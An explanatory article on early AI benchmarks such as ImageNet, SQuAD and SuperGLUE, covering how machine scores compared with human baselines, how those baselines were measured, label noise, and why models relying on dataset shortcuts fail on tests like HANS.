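# Early AI benchmark scores against human baselines, and what the failures show

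## What did the early tests ask, and how did machines score against people?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Between about 2012 and 2022, many of the best-known benchmarks tested things people find easy, such as naming the object in a photograph, answering a question about a paragraph, or working out what a pronoun refers to. Researchers usually reported a human score alongside the machine scores, and on some of these tests a machine passed the human score in under two years. Systems from this period also made errors that no person would make. Researchers still argue about how much the scores and errors show about what the systems can do.

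*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) dates the use of shared datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s. Before that, the best-known proposal for testing a machine's intelligence was the Turing test of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. One complaint was that the test has no continuous scale, so a slightly better machine does not get a slightly higher score. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) describes benchmarks as the alternative because they always produce a numerical score.

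### The parts of a benchmark

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset of it with 1,000 categories, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Each photograph is an item, and the answer key gives it one category name, such as "cowboy boot". Contestants built their systems using about 1.2 million labelled training images, then ran them on 100,000 test images and sent the guesses to a server for marking. The organisers kept the test labels back, since a system that had seen them could have simply stored them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) credits the fixed split between training and test images, along with the public ranking, with making direct comparison between models possible.

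The Visual Question Answering benchmark (VQA) pairs photographs with questions about them. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) split the benchmark's test set into four parts. Teams could submit to the first as often as they liked, for debugging. The second fed the public leaderboard, the third decided the contest, and the organisers never published results on the fourth. A much higher score on the leaderboard part than on the secret fourth part suggested that a team had fitted its system to the leaderboard.

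The metric turns guesses into a score. ImageNet's main metric was top-5 error. A system names five categories for each image, and the organisers count the image as correct if any of the five matches the key:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the $j$-th guess for image $i$ matches the key and 1 if it does not. The test allows five guesses because a photograph may show several of the 1,000 kinds of object while the key names only one. Top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, is much stricter. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports a network with a top-5 error of 13.34% and a top-1 error of 33.82%.

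Answers in words need other metrics. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. Exact match gives credit only when the system's answer matches the answer key word for word. The F1 score gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that are in the system's answer). If the key is "large brown suitcase" and the system answers "brown suitcase", exact match is 0, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

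VQA has ten people's answers to each question instead of a single right one, and its rule is

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

If seven people wrote "white", two wrote "tan" and one wrote "off-white", a system gets full marks for "white", two thirds for "tan" and one third for "off-white". The organisers then average over subsets of nine people, so that the same rule applies to machines and humans. People who look at the picture do not score 100%, because they disagree with each other and the marking gives no credit for synonyms.

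The chance level is the score that random guessing would get. It is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and 0.5% for top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which allows five guesses among a thousand categories. The human baseline is the score that a specified person or group, such as one trained annotator or a crowd of online workers, gets under specified conditions.

### How a machine takes a test

An image classifier of the 2010s is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a number for each category. It must choose from these categories, and its five guesses are the ones with the largest numbers. The first VQA models had a similar design, with the question as a second input. The best model Agrawal and colleagues built turned the picture and the question into two lists of numbers, multiplied them together, and picked one of the 1,000 most common answers in the training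 data. Those 1,000 made up 82.67% of the training answers, and the model could not give any others.

BERT, which Google released in October 2018, is a language model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict missing words. To prepare it for a benchmark, researchers add a small output layer and train the whole network further on the benchmark's training items, a step called fine-tuning. For SQuAD, the added layer picks the first and last words of the answer in the passage; for a yes-or-no task, it produces a score for each answer. Researchers normally fine-tune a separate copy for each task, so the system being tested is specialized for that task.

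GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, could be tested without fine-tuning. The tester writes a prompt, which might contain an instruction, then some solved examples, then the new item. The text the model generates next is its answer. On multiple-choice items, the tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Because testing doesn't change the model, the same copy can be used for every test. It sees a few dozen examples, where a fine-tuned model may have seen thousands. Its score also depends on how the tester words the prompt.

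### Why a raw score misleads

The normalised score puts the chance level and the human baseline into one figure:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance level}}{\text{human baseline} - \text{chance level}}$$

The normalised score is 0% for a system that scores at chance level and 100% for one that equals the human baseline. It can be negative or exceed 100%. On a test with four options per item, the chance level is 25%. If a model gets 55% and people get 95%, the normalised score is (55 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 30/70, or 43%.

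The model's raw score of 55%, and the 58% that comes from dividing it by the human 95%, both overstate its performance because they include the 25 points expected from guessing alone. Suppose that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. A model that scores 55% then knows 40% of the items and gets another 15 points by guessing on the other 60%. People who score 95% know about 93%. Dividing 40 by 93 gives 43% again, which is where the formula comes from. Real test-takers can often rule out one option without knowing the answer, so the 43% isn't a literal count of known items, but it is a fairer summary than 55%.

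The adjusted score depends heavily on the number of options. With two options and the same human baseline of 95%, a score of 55% becomes (55 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 11%. Subtracting chance barely changes ImageNet scores because the chance level is so low.

On open-ended tests, it is less obvious what baseline to subtract. Picking at random from VQA's 1,000 common answers scores close to zero, but Agrawal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%. Their best model reached 58.16% and people 83.30%. With a baseline of zero, the model achieves 70% of the human score, but this falls to about 53% if the "yes" score is first subtracted from both. The second figure is approximate because the 29.66% comes from a different part of the test set. Always answering "yes" is not strictly a chance level, but it seems the more sensible baseline because it requires neither looking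 at the picture nor reading the question.

### The early record

The table lists six benchmarks in order of first appearance. Scores are percentages or points out of 100. Higher is better except on ImageNet, where the figures are error rates.

| Benchmark and metric | First appeared | First machine score | Human baseline | Baseline passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest, top-5 error | 2010 | 28.2 (2010 winner) | 5.1 | February 2015 (4.94) |
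| Winograd Schema Challenge, accuracy | 2011; first contest 2016 | 58 (2016 winner) | about 92 | No agreed date; above 90 in 2019 |
| VQA, accuracy | May 2015 | 58.16 (makers' best model) | 83.30 | November 2021, on version 2.0 (81.26 against 80.83) |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 86.8, later 91.2 | September 2018, against the later figure |
| GLUE, average of nine tasks | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By July 2019 (88.4) |
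| SuperGLUE, average of eight tasks | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 (90.3) |

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from Toronto entered a large convolutional neural network, a design that slides small learned filters across the image, and got 16.4%; the runner-up had 26.2%. By 2014 nearly every team used such networks, and the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error of 6.7%, still worse than the human figure of 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues published. In February 2015 He and colleagues at Microsoft reported 4.94% from several networks combined, which they believed was the first published result below the human error. Their best single network had 5.71%. Some accounts, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), say ResNet was first. ResNet won the 2015 contest with 3.57% and was the first contest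 winner to beat the human figure, but the February result came earlier.

VQA's questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Agrawal and colleagues told online workers about a smart robot that could name every object in a scene, and asked them to stump it with questions that any human could answer by looking. The workers wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs. Other workers, shown a sample of 10,000 questions, thought that a child of eight or younger could answer about 55% of them. *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016) reports that the entry from the University of California, Berkeley and Sony led the table for the 2016 contest with 66.47%, compared with 54.06% for the organisers' own baseline.

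No one passed 83.30% on the original test before researchers moved on to a new version. As *Visual question answering* (2025) explains, version 2.0 was a response to strong language bias in the first, where the wording of a question often gave the answer away. People scored 80.83% on the new version. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, reported 81.26% for a system from Alibaba. It was a large assembly: 46 models voted on ordinary questions, one specialist module read text in the image, another read clocks, and a further network decided which of these should answer. Its lead came entirely from one kind of question:

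| VQA 2.0 question type | People | Alibaba's system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 95.48 | 93.55 |
| Number | 81.29 | 72.01 |
| Other | 67.97 | 72.67 |
| Overall | 80.83 | 81.26 |

The system that passed the human baseline still scored nine points below people on questions with numerical answers, which include counting questions. Yan and colleagues point to counting and reading text as weaknesses.

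Scores rose faster on SQuAD. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported an F1 of 51.0 for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, compared with 20 for a cruder baseline and 86.8 for people. Five months later, *NewsQA* (2016) put the best published model at 77.8. It also quoted a human score of 90.5, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.221, so the human figure rose along with the machine scores. The first system to pass 91.221 did so in September 2018. The date would be earlier against the original 86.8, or by exact match, the other metric, on which systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly passed the human score of 82.304 in January 2018. A claim that machines "beat people at SQuAD" can therefore be checked only if it specifies the metric and the human figure.

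Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, the smallest of the six tests, in 2011 and meant it to be hard to cheat. One item describes a trophy that will not go into a suitcase "because it was too big", and asks which of the two things was too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same structure, so grammar doesn't help, and Storks and colleagues conclude that the solver needs outside knowledge, in this case that a container must be larger than its contents. The first contest, in 2016, had only 60 test questions, and the best entry got 58% of them right. People scored about 92% in a separate experiment on published schemas. In 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar problems reached 90% on a larger collection of schemas. Because that score is so close to the human figure, people disagree about when, or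 whether, machines passed the test.

GLUE and SuperGLUE each average a system's scores across several language tasks. GLUE's tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The best system in the 2018 GLUE paper averaged 70.0. BERT scored 80.5 that October, and by the following July the top entry had reached 88.4, above the human score of 87.1. By then SuperGLUE had been published, with eight tasks chosen to be harder, including one built from Winograd schemas. The strongest version of BERT in the SuperGLUE paper scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 in January 2021.

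### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

In between came GPT-3. OpenAI's 2020 paper gives it an average of 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 solved examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 and far below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0. The average hides a very uneven profile. Four of the tasks offer two options, so the chance level is 50% on each and normalised scores are easy to compute:

| Task | What an item asks | GPT-3 | Human baseline | Normalised score |
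|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | 92.0 | 100 | 84% |
| Winograd schemas | Does this pronoun refer to this noun? | 80.1 | 100 | 60% |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 69.0 | 93.6 | 44% |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 49.4 | 80.0 | −2% |

On COPA, GPT-3 was within three points of the best fine-tuned system. On ReCoRD, where the solver fills a gap in a statement about a news article, it scored 91.1 F1, close to the human score of 91.7. But it did no better than chance on WiC ("word in context"), where the solver judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A typical item would pair "bank" in a sentence about a river with "bank" in a sentence about a loan. OpenAI's researchers tried several other wordings of the prompt without getting a strong result. BERT,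 a much smaller model, scored about 70% after fine-tuning.

Most of these tests no longer distinguish between leading systems. ImageNet's classification contest ended in 2017, when the winning system had an error rate of 2.25%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls "its job as a benchmark essentially done".

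## How were the human baselines measured, and can they be trusted?

The human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student in the Stanford lab that ran the contest. When GoogLeNet won in 2014, he wanted to know how well people would do on the same task. The contest's labels came from people but didn't measure this, because the labellers had a different task, as Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. To collect photographs of Border Terriers, the organisers searched the web for the name and paid online workers to say whether each picture showed one. A contestant has to choose from 1,000 categories, and someone who can confirm a Border Terrier may well fail to pick the name from a list that includes more than a hundred other breeds.

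Karpathy built a web page that showed a photograph beside the full list of categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. He thought of hiring online workers, then undergraduates, but the task proved too hard even for labmates who had worked on the contest for some time. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but people still had error rates of 13% to 15%. In the end he did the job himself, practising on 500 images and then labelling 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute.

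On those 1,500 images, Karpathy had a top-5 error of 5.1% and GoogLeNet had 6.8%. If the two were equally good, a lead that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. One other person practised on 100 images and then labelled 258. Their error was 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images. Later papers quoted Karpathy's 5.1% as the "human level".

ImageNet has more than 120 kinds of dog, and 37% of Karpathy's errors came from fine distinctions among dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds that he could see clearly. Another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list, and 5% from example pictures that didn't show how much a category varies. About two thirds of his errors therefore came from not knowing the contest's categories well enough, and they are weak evidence of how well he could see what was in a photograph.

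### The claims of 2015

Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015, compared with Karpathy's 5.1%. That difference amounts to two or three images in his sample of 1,500. It is not statistically significant, because a sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about 1.1 points on either side of his figure. His true error rate could easily have been 4.5% or 5.7%.

In its announcement, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Microsoft wrote that its system had for the first time "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects. In their paper, the researchers cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. The simpler claim persisted, and Stanford's AI Index Report for 2024, as quoted in Karlsson's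 critical blog post *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, still dated the passing of the human baseline in image classification to 2015.

Karpathy objected almost immediately to using a single number for human accuracy. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote in an update dated 14 February 2015. He argued that people make fewer errors with more effort and expertise, and that he and his less patient labmates were at different points on that curve. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get the error down to 3%.

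AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds results for the low end of the human range. Five untrained people took the test on Karpathy's web page with no time limit, and their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. They were staff and friends, so they don't represent the general public. The table shows how much the date when AI reached "human level" depends on which human is used for comparison.

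| People | Practice | Top-5 error (%) | First contest winner with a lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five untrained people | None | 19 (median) | 2012 (16.4) |
| Karpathy's labmates | Almost none | Up to 15 | 2013 (11.7) |
| The other trained labeller | 100 images | 12.0 | 2013 (11.7) |
| Karpathy | 500 images | 5.1 | 2015 (3.57) |
| A group of dedicated experts (Karpathy's guess) | Extensive | 3 | 2017 at the latest (2.25) |

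### Five labellers and a better answer key

The most thorough human test on ImageNet came five years later, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year comparing five trained people with a wide range of networks, and began by fixing the scoring.

Top-1 accuracy is too strict for photographs that contain several objects. A picture of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, and one wedding photograph was labeled "picket fence" because of the fence in the background. Top-5 accuracy is too lenient, because a system that recognizes a turtle can list all five of ImageNet's turtle categories and is certain to be marked correct without telling them apart.

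The team instead measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a test-taker's single guess as correct if it matches any valid label for the image. To find the valid labels, three team members spent three months marking as right or wrong each of the 182,597 distinct guesses that 72 networks had made on 40,683 images. About 18% of the images in the original set had more than one correct label. Compared with the new measure, top-1 accuracy understated a typical network's performance by 8.9 points and top-5 overstated it by 7.4.

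The five labellers, all members of the research team, then trained on the weaknesses Karpathy had identified. They practised on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult families with immediate feedback, consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, and wrote a guide of about 400 pages on how to tell the categories apart. During the test they could look at the guide and at 100 example pictures per category, while Karpathy had 13. Each labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, which took a median of 36 hours.

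Half of the 2,000 images came from the original ImageNet collection. The other half came from a new test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Networks lost 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on the new images. Shankar's team wanted to know whether people would lose as much.

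| Test-taker | Original images | New images | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original images, the best network of 2020, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored higher than two of the five people and lower than the other three. The networks of early 2015, when the first superhuman claims were made, scored 3 to 9 points below the five people on the same measure. By this measure, networks reached rough parity with people in 2020 rather than 2015.

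The average also hides a difference between animals and objects. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five people beat the best network. They scored on average 3.3 points higher than on the whole set, while the network scored slightly lower. When Shankar and colleagues left out only the dogs, the people gained 1.9 points on average and the best network 0.6. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 images that every network got wrong, 19 showed objects. Much of the networks' apparent equality with people thus came from naming breeds and species, which few people need to do.

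Each person's scores on the old and new images were within a point of each other, while the best network's score dropped by 5.9 points on the new ones. The new images were no harder for people, so it is hard to attribute the network's drop simply to harder images.

The five labellers were motivated researchers, so they don't represent people in general. Three of them had seen the test images while preparing the answer key, though they stayed away from the data for six months before they began training. The team also judged its own guesses. To limit bias, the labellers could not look up their guesses after the test, and the organisers mixed in guesses from networks for them to judge. Persons D and E, who had never seen the images before, still beat the best network, although D's lead on the original images was only 0.2 points. The human advantage on objects and on new images is much too large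 for these effects to be a likely explanation.

### Human scores on language tests

Nobody spent 36 hours preparing for the language benchmarks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into how researchers had produced the human scores for SQuAD and SuperGLUE. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

For SQuAD 1.1, at least three online workers marked the answer to each question in the passage. The makers took one of these answers as the "human" attempt and scored it against the others. The resulting figure measures how often workers chose the same words. If the human attempt is "1066" and the other two answers are "in 1066", it loses the exact-match point even though all three workers understood the passage. The attempt also had one fewer answer to match than a machine scored against the full set would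 have. Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated human performance. The makers paid these workers $9 an hour and advised them to do five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds per question.

For SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that have no answer in the passage, the human baseline was the majority answer among an average of 4.8 collected per question. The original SQuAD baseline, also called human performance, used the answer of one hurried worker.

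Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman measured GLUE's human baseline in 2019. For RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their workers read a set of guidelines and practised on 20 examples. Guessing gives 50% on this task, and workers needed at least 65% on the practice examples to go on to the real test. Five workers then answered each of 500 test items, and the majority answers scored 93.6%. SuperGLUE later used this figure as its human baseline for RTE.

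SuperGLUE's other human scores came from several different procedures:

| Task | Who answered | Test items | What the score measures | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (same word sense or not) | Four annotators, none a dictionary expert | 300 of 1,400 | Average of the individuals | 80.0 |
| RTE | Workers who passed a short practice round | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6 |
| MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | Four native speakers | All 166 | Majority of the four | 81.8 |
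| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Workers at or above the median in practice | 100 | Majority of five | 89.0 |
| COPA (cause or effect) | As for BoolQ | 100 | Majority of five | 100 |

By the time of the review, the best systems beat the human scores on six of ten SuperGLUE tasks, counting two diagnostic sets that are left out of the average. Declerck and colleagues consider the comparison unfair, partly because on almost every task the machines answered the full test set and people answered only part of it (3% for BoolQ). They also suggest that poor pay may have led to careless work. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, the news-article task, to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers ran themselves. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, where 18.2% of the human answers were wrong.

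The small samples make the human scores imprecise. If people get 89 of 100 BoolQ questions right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so their score on the full test could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The best system's 92.4% lies within that range. DeBERTa's half-point lead on the SuperGLUE average in January 2021, 90.3 against 89.8, is too small to show that it had overtaken the people who took the test, let alone people in general.

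### When the answer key is wrong

Label noise, meaning wrong or disputable answers in the key, can make a model score higher than a person who makes no mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 of 100 test items. A person who answers all 100 correctly scores 94. A model that gives the key's wrong answer on those 6 items and answers 90 of the other 94 correctly scores 96.

| | Truly correct | Score against the key |
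|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 94 |
| Model | 90 | 96 |

The model scores two points higher than a person who answers every item correctly, even though it is actually ten points less accurate. This happens whenever a model reproduces more wrong labels than it misses correctly labeled items. Here it reproduces six wrong labels and misses four correctly labeled items.

A model can reproduce labelling mistakes because the training labels usually come from the same process as the test labels. If the workers who labelled a set of bird photographs mistook one species for another, they did so in both the training and test sets, and a model trained on their labels learns the same mistake. A model can't predict random errors, so those lower the scores of people and machines alike. Declerck and colleagues make the same point about language tests, where a system can pick up accidental patterns that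 link training items to test items, but people who haven't seen the training items can't.

They also give examples of incorrect answer keys. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key lists "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel.

Estimates of the noise in ImageNet's labels depend on how noise is defined. Karpathy found about 5 plainly wrong labels in his 1,500 images, or 0.3%. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports a relabelling of 50,000 images in which five people assessed every proposed label. The researchers combined these judgements and discarded 3,163 images, about 6%, that had no acceptable label left. Many other labels are true but arbitrary. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), more than a fifth of the images contain two or more of the listed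 objects, and for nearly a third of those the official label isn't the object that people judge to be the main one. When an image contains several listed objects, a test-taker has to guess which true answer is the official one. Practice on ImageNet's own labels makes this easier, and the networks were trained on 1.2 million of them.

### Certifying a superhuman score

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, a model can be proven more accurate than people even without a perfect answer key. The method sets an upper bound on the people's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, then checks whether the model's lower bound is above the people's upper bound.

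The ceiling comes from how often annotators agree. Two people who are both right about an item must give the same answer. If each is right with probability $p$, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then they are both right at least $p^2$ of the time, so they agree at least that often. Turned round, $p$ can't be larger than the square root of their agreement. For $K$ annotators the bound on average accuracy is

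$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer of annotator $i$. The sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with himself, which makes the ceiling somewhat too high when there are only a few annotators. With a large group who agree with each other on 81% of items, the average annotator can be right at most 90% of the time.

The floor is the model's rate of agreement with the combined human answer, usually the majority vote:

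$$L = P(\ell_M = \ell_G) \le P(\ell_M = \ell_\star)$$

Here $\ell_M$ is the model's answer, $\ell_G$ is the majority's answer, and $\ell_\star$ is the true answer, which can remain unknown. The inequality holds if, on items where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. In that case, a model that agrees with the majority on 93% of items is right at least 93% of the time, so it beats an average annotator whose accuracy is at most 90%.

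Both figures come from a finite sample of $N$ items, so the method attaches a confidence to the result:

$$S = 1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2}$$

$t_u$ and $t_l$ are allowances for sampling error in the ceiling and the floor, and they add up to the gap between the two. With the example's three-point gap, 10,000 items give about 99% confidence and 1,000 items give almost none. Few of the human baselines above used even 1,000 items.

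Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on artificial tasks where a rule determines the true answer, then applied the method to real data on sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and on whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that several recent models were superhuman with high probability.

Two years later, Declerck and colleagues doubted that systems had superhuman abilities in language at all. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because "superhuman" in the proof means more accurate than the average annotator in one particular pool. Hurried, low-paid annotators will agree less often, which lowers the ceiling and makes the certificate easier to get. A certificate based on such a pool would not be evidence that the model beats a careful reader.

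The assumption behind the floor is the most worrying one. In the example with six bad labels, the model repeats every mistake in the key, which the assumption rules out. It agrees with the key on 96% of items but its true accuracy is 90%, so the supposed floor is six points too high. A model that has learned from labels with systematic mistakes can violate the assumption in the same way, and this is difficult to check without the true answers. The method also assumes that every item has one true answer. When people disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, the method counts their disagreement as inaccuracy, which lowers the ceiling again. The proof is sound, but a certificate for a real benchmark can be trusted only to the extent that these assumptions are justified.

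Human baselines for newer systems have much the same faults. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and used it to assess how researchers designed, carried out and reported each baseline. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and machines reliably. They add that the checklist can also help researchers run and report human baselines.

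### What "human level" can mean

A claim that a system has reached human level may refer to the average person, an expert, the best of several people, or a majority vote. The same people can produce very different figures. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of two-option items right, and that their mistakes are independent. The average person scores 80%. The majority of the five is right whenever at least three of them are:

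$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} \approx 0.942$$

A system that scores 90% can be well above human level if the baseline is an average of individuals, but below it if the baseline is a majority vote. SuperGLUE combines both kinds of baseline in one human average. Its human score of 80.0 on WiC is an average of individuals, while its human score of 93.6 on RTE is a majority vote.

Voting helps less in practice, because people tend to get the same items wrong. Karpathy and the other ImageNet labeller had 204 images in common. Karpathy got 11 wrong and the other person 24. If their mistakes were independent, they would have overlapped on about one image, but they overlapped on five, and the answer key was wrong for two of those.

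"Best of several" can mean the score of the group's highest-scoring member, such as person E in the 2020 ImageNet study, or the score when an item counts as correct if anyone in the group got it right. The second method gives a human error of 2.4% on the 204 shared images, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. An actual group could not count on achieving that error rate, since its members would have to know each time which of them was right.

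An expert baseline is hard to obtain because the expertise has to match the test. An ImageNet expert would have to know 118 dog breeds and the wording of 1,000 category names, and there may have been no such person before Karpathy practised for it. An average person's score on ImageNet mostly measures unfamiliarity with the list of categories.

The machine scores need the same care. Microsoft compared the combined answers of several networks with those of one man, and its best single network did worse than he did.

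## Why could a system match people on a test and still fail simple variations?

Even a comparison with a carefully measured human baseline covers only the number of right answers, and a system can reach those answers differently from the way people do. It may use a shortcut, which is a cue that lets it answer benchmark items correctly without the ability the benchmark is named after. A system that relies on a shortcut does well while the items contain the cue but fails when small changes remove it, including changes that hardly trouble people.

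An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was reacting to involuntary signals from its handler. Benjamin Heinzerling applied the name to language models in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient in 2019.

### How cues get into the data

SNLI and MNLI are two large datasets for natural language inference, the same kind of task as RTE. To build them, researchers showed online workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three new sentences, the hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). A system receives a premise and one hypothesis and has to choose the label.

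Workers found quick ways to write these sentences. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis replaces the details with "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The false one adds the word "not".

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found such habits throughout both collections. True hypotheses tend to replace "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample answer turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Neutral hypotheses often add words like "sad" or "because". False ones often contain "nobody" or "never", or have someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Some patterns nearly determine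 the label. According to *HypoNLI* (2020), SNLI hypotheses in which "dog" comes before "sleeping" have the same label 97.5% of the time.

A neural network learns these patterns because training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in whatever way reduces errors on the training items. If most hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, the network makes fewer errors once it links "nobody" to that label, whether or not it compares the two sentences. The same kind of workers wrote the test items, so the link works there too, and the network's reliance on it can't be detected from the test score.

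Researchers can check whether a test allows shortcuts by hiding information needed to answer it properly. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, using only its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise there is nothing to compare, so the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always giving the most common label.

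This proves that the cues exist, but not that better systems use them. To test that, the team divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong, and ran three leading systems on both. The best system scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. A system that used only the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard items, so these systems were doing something more. They may have been comparing the two sentences or using another kind of shortcut.

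### Rules that usually work

Some cues depend on how the two sentences match, and a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks had learned three rules of this kind. Each rule predicts entailment whenever a condition holds:

| Condition | An item where the rule works | An item where it fails |
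|---|---|---|
| The premise contains every word of the hypothesis | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
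| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

The rules are wrong, but training on MNLI does little to correct them. Its training set has 2,158 items that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network could classify them correctly with another shortcut.

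McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 items for each. The rules give the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the rest. The team trained four systems on MNLI, including BERT, and tested them on HANS, where the only options were "entailment" and "not entailment". All four were nearly perfect on the items where the rules work but mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for a newly trained BERT, which scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the items where the overlap rule fails.

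Scores so far below chance are more informative than scores at chance. If the sentences were just too difficult, the system would guess and get about half of them right. To get almost all of them wrong, it has to give the same wrong answer almost every time, as the rules predict.

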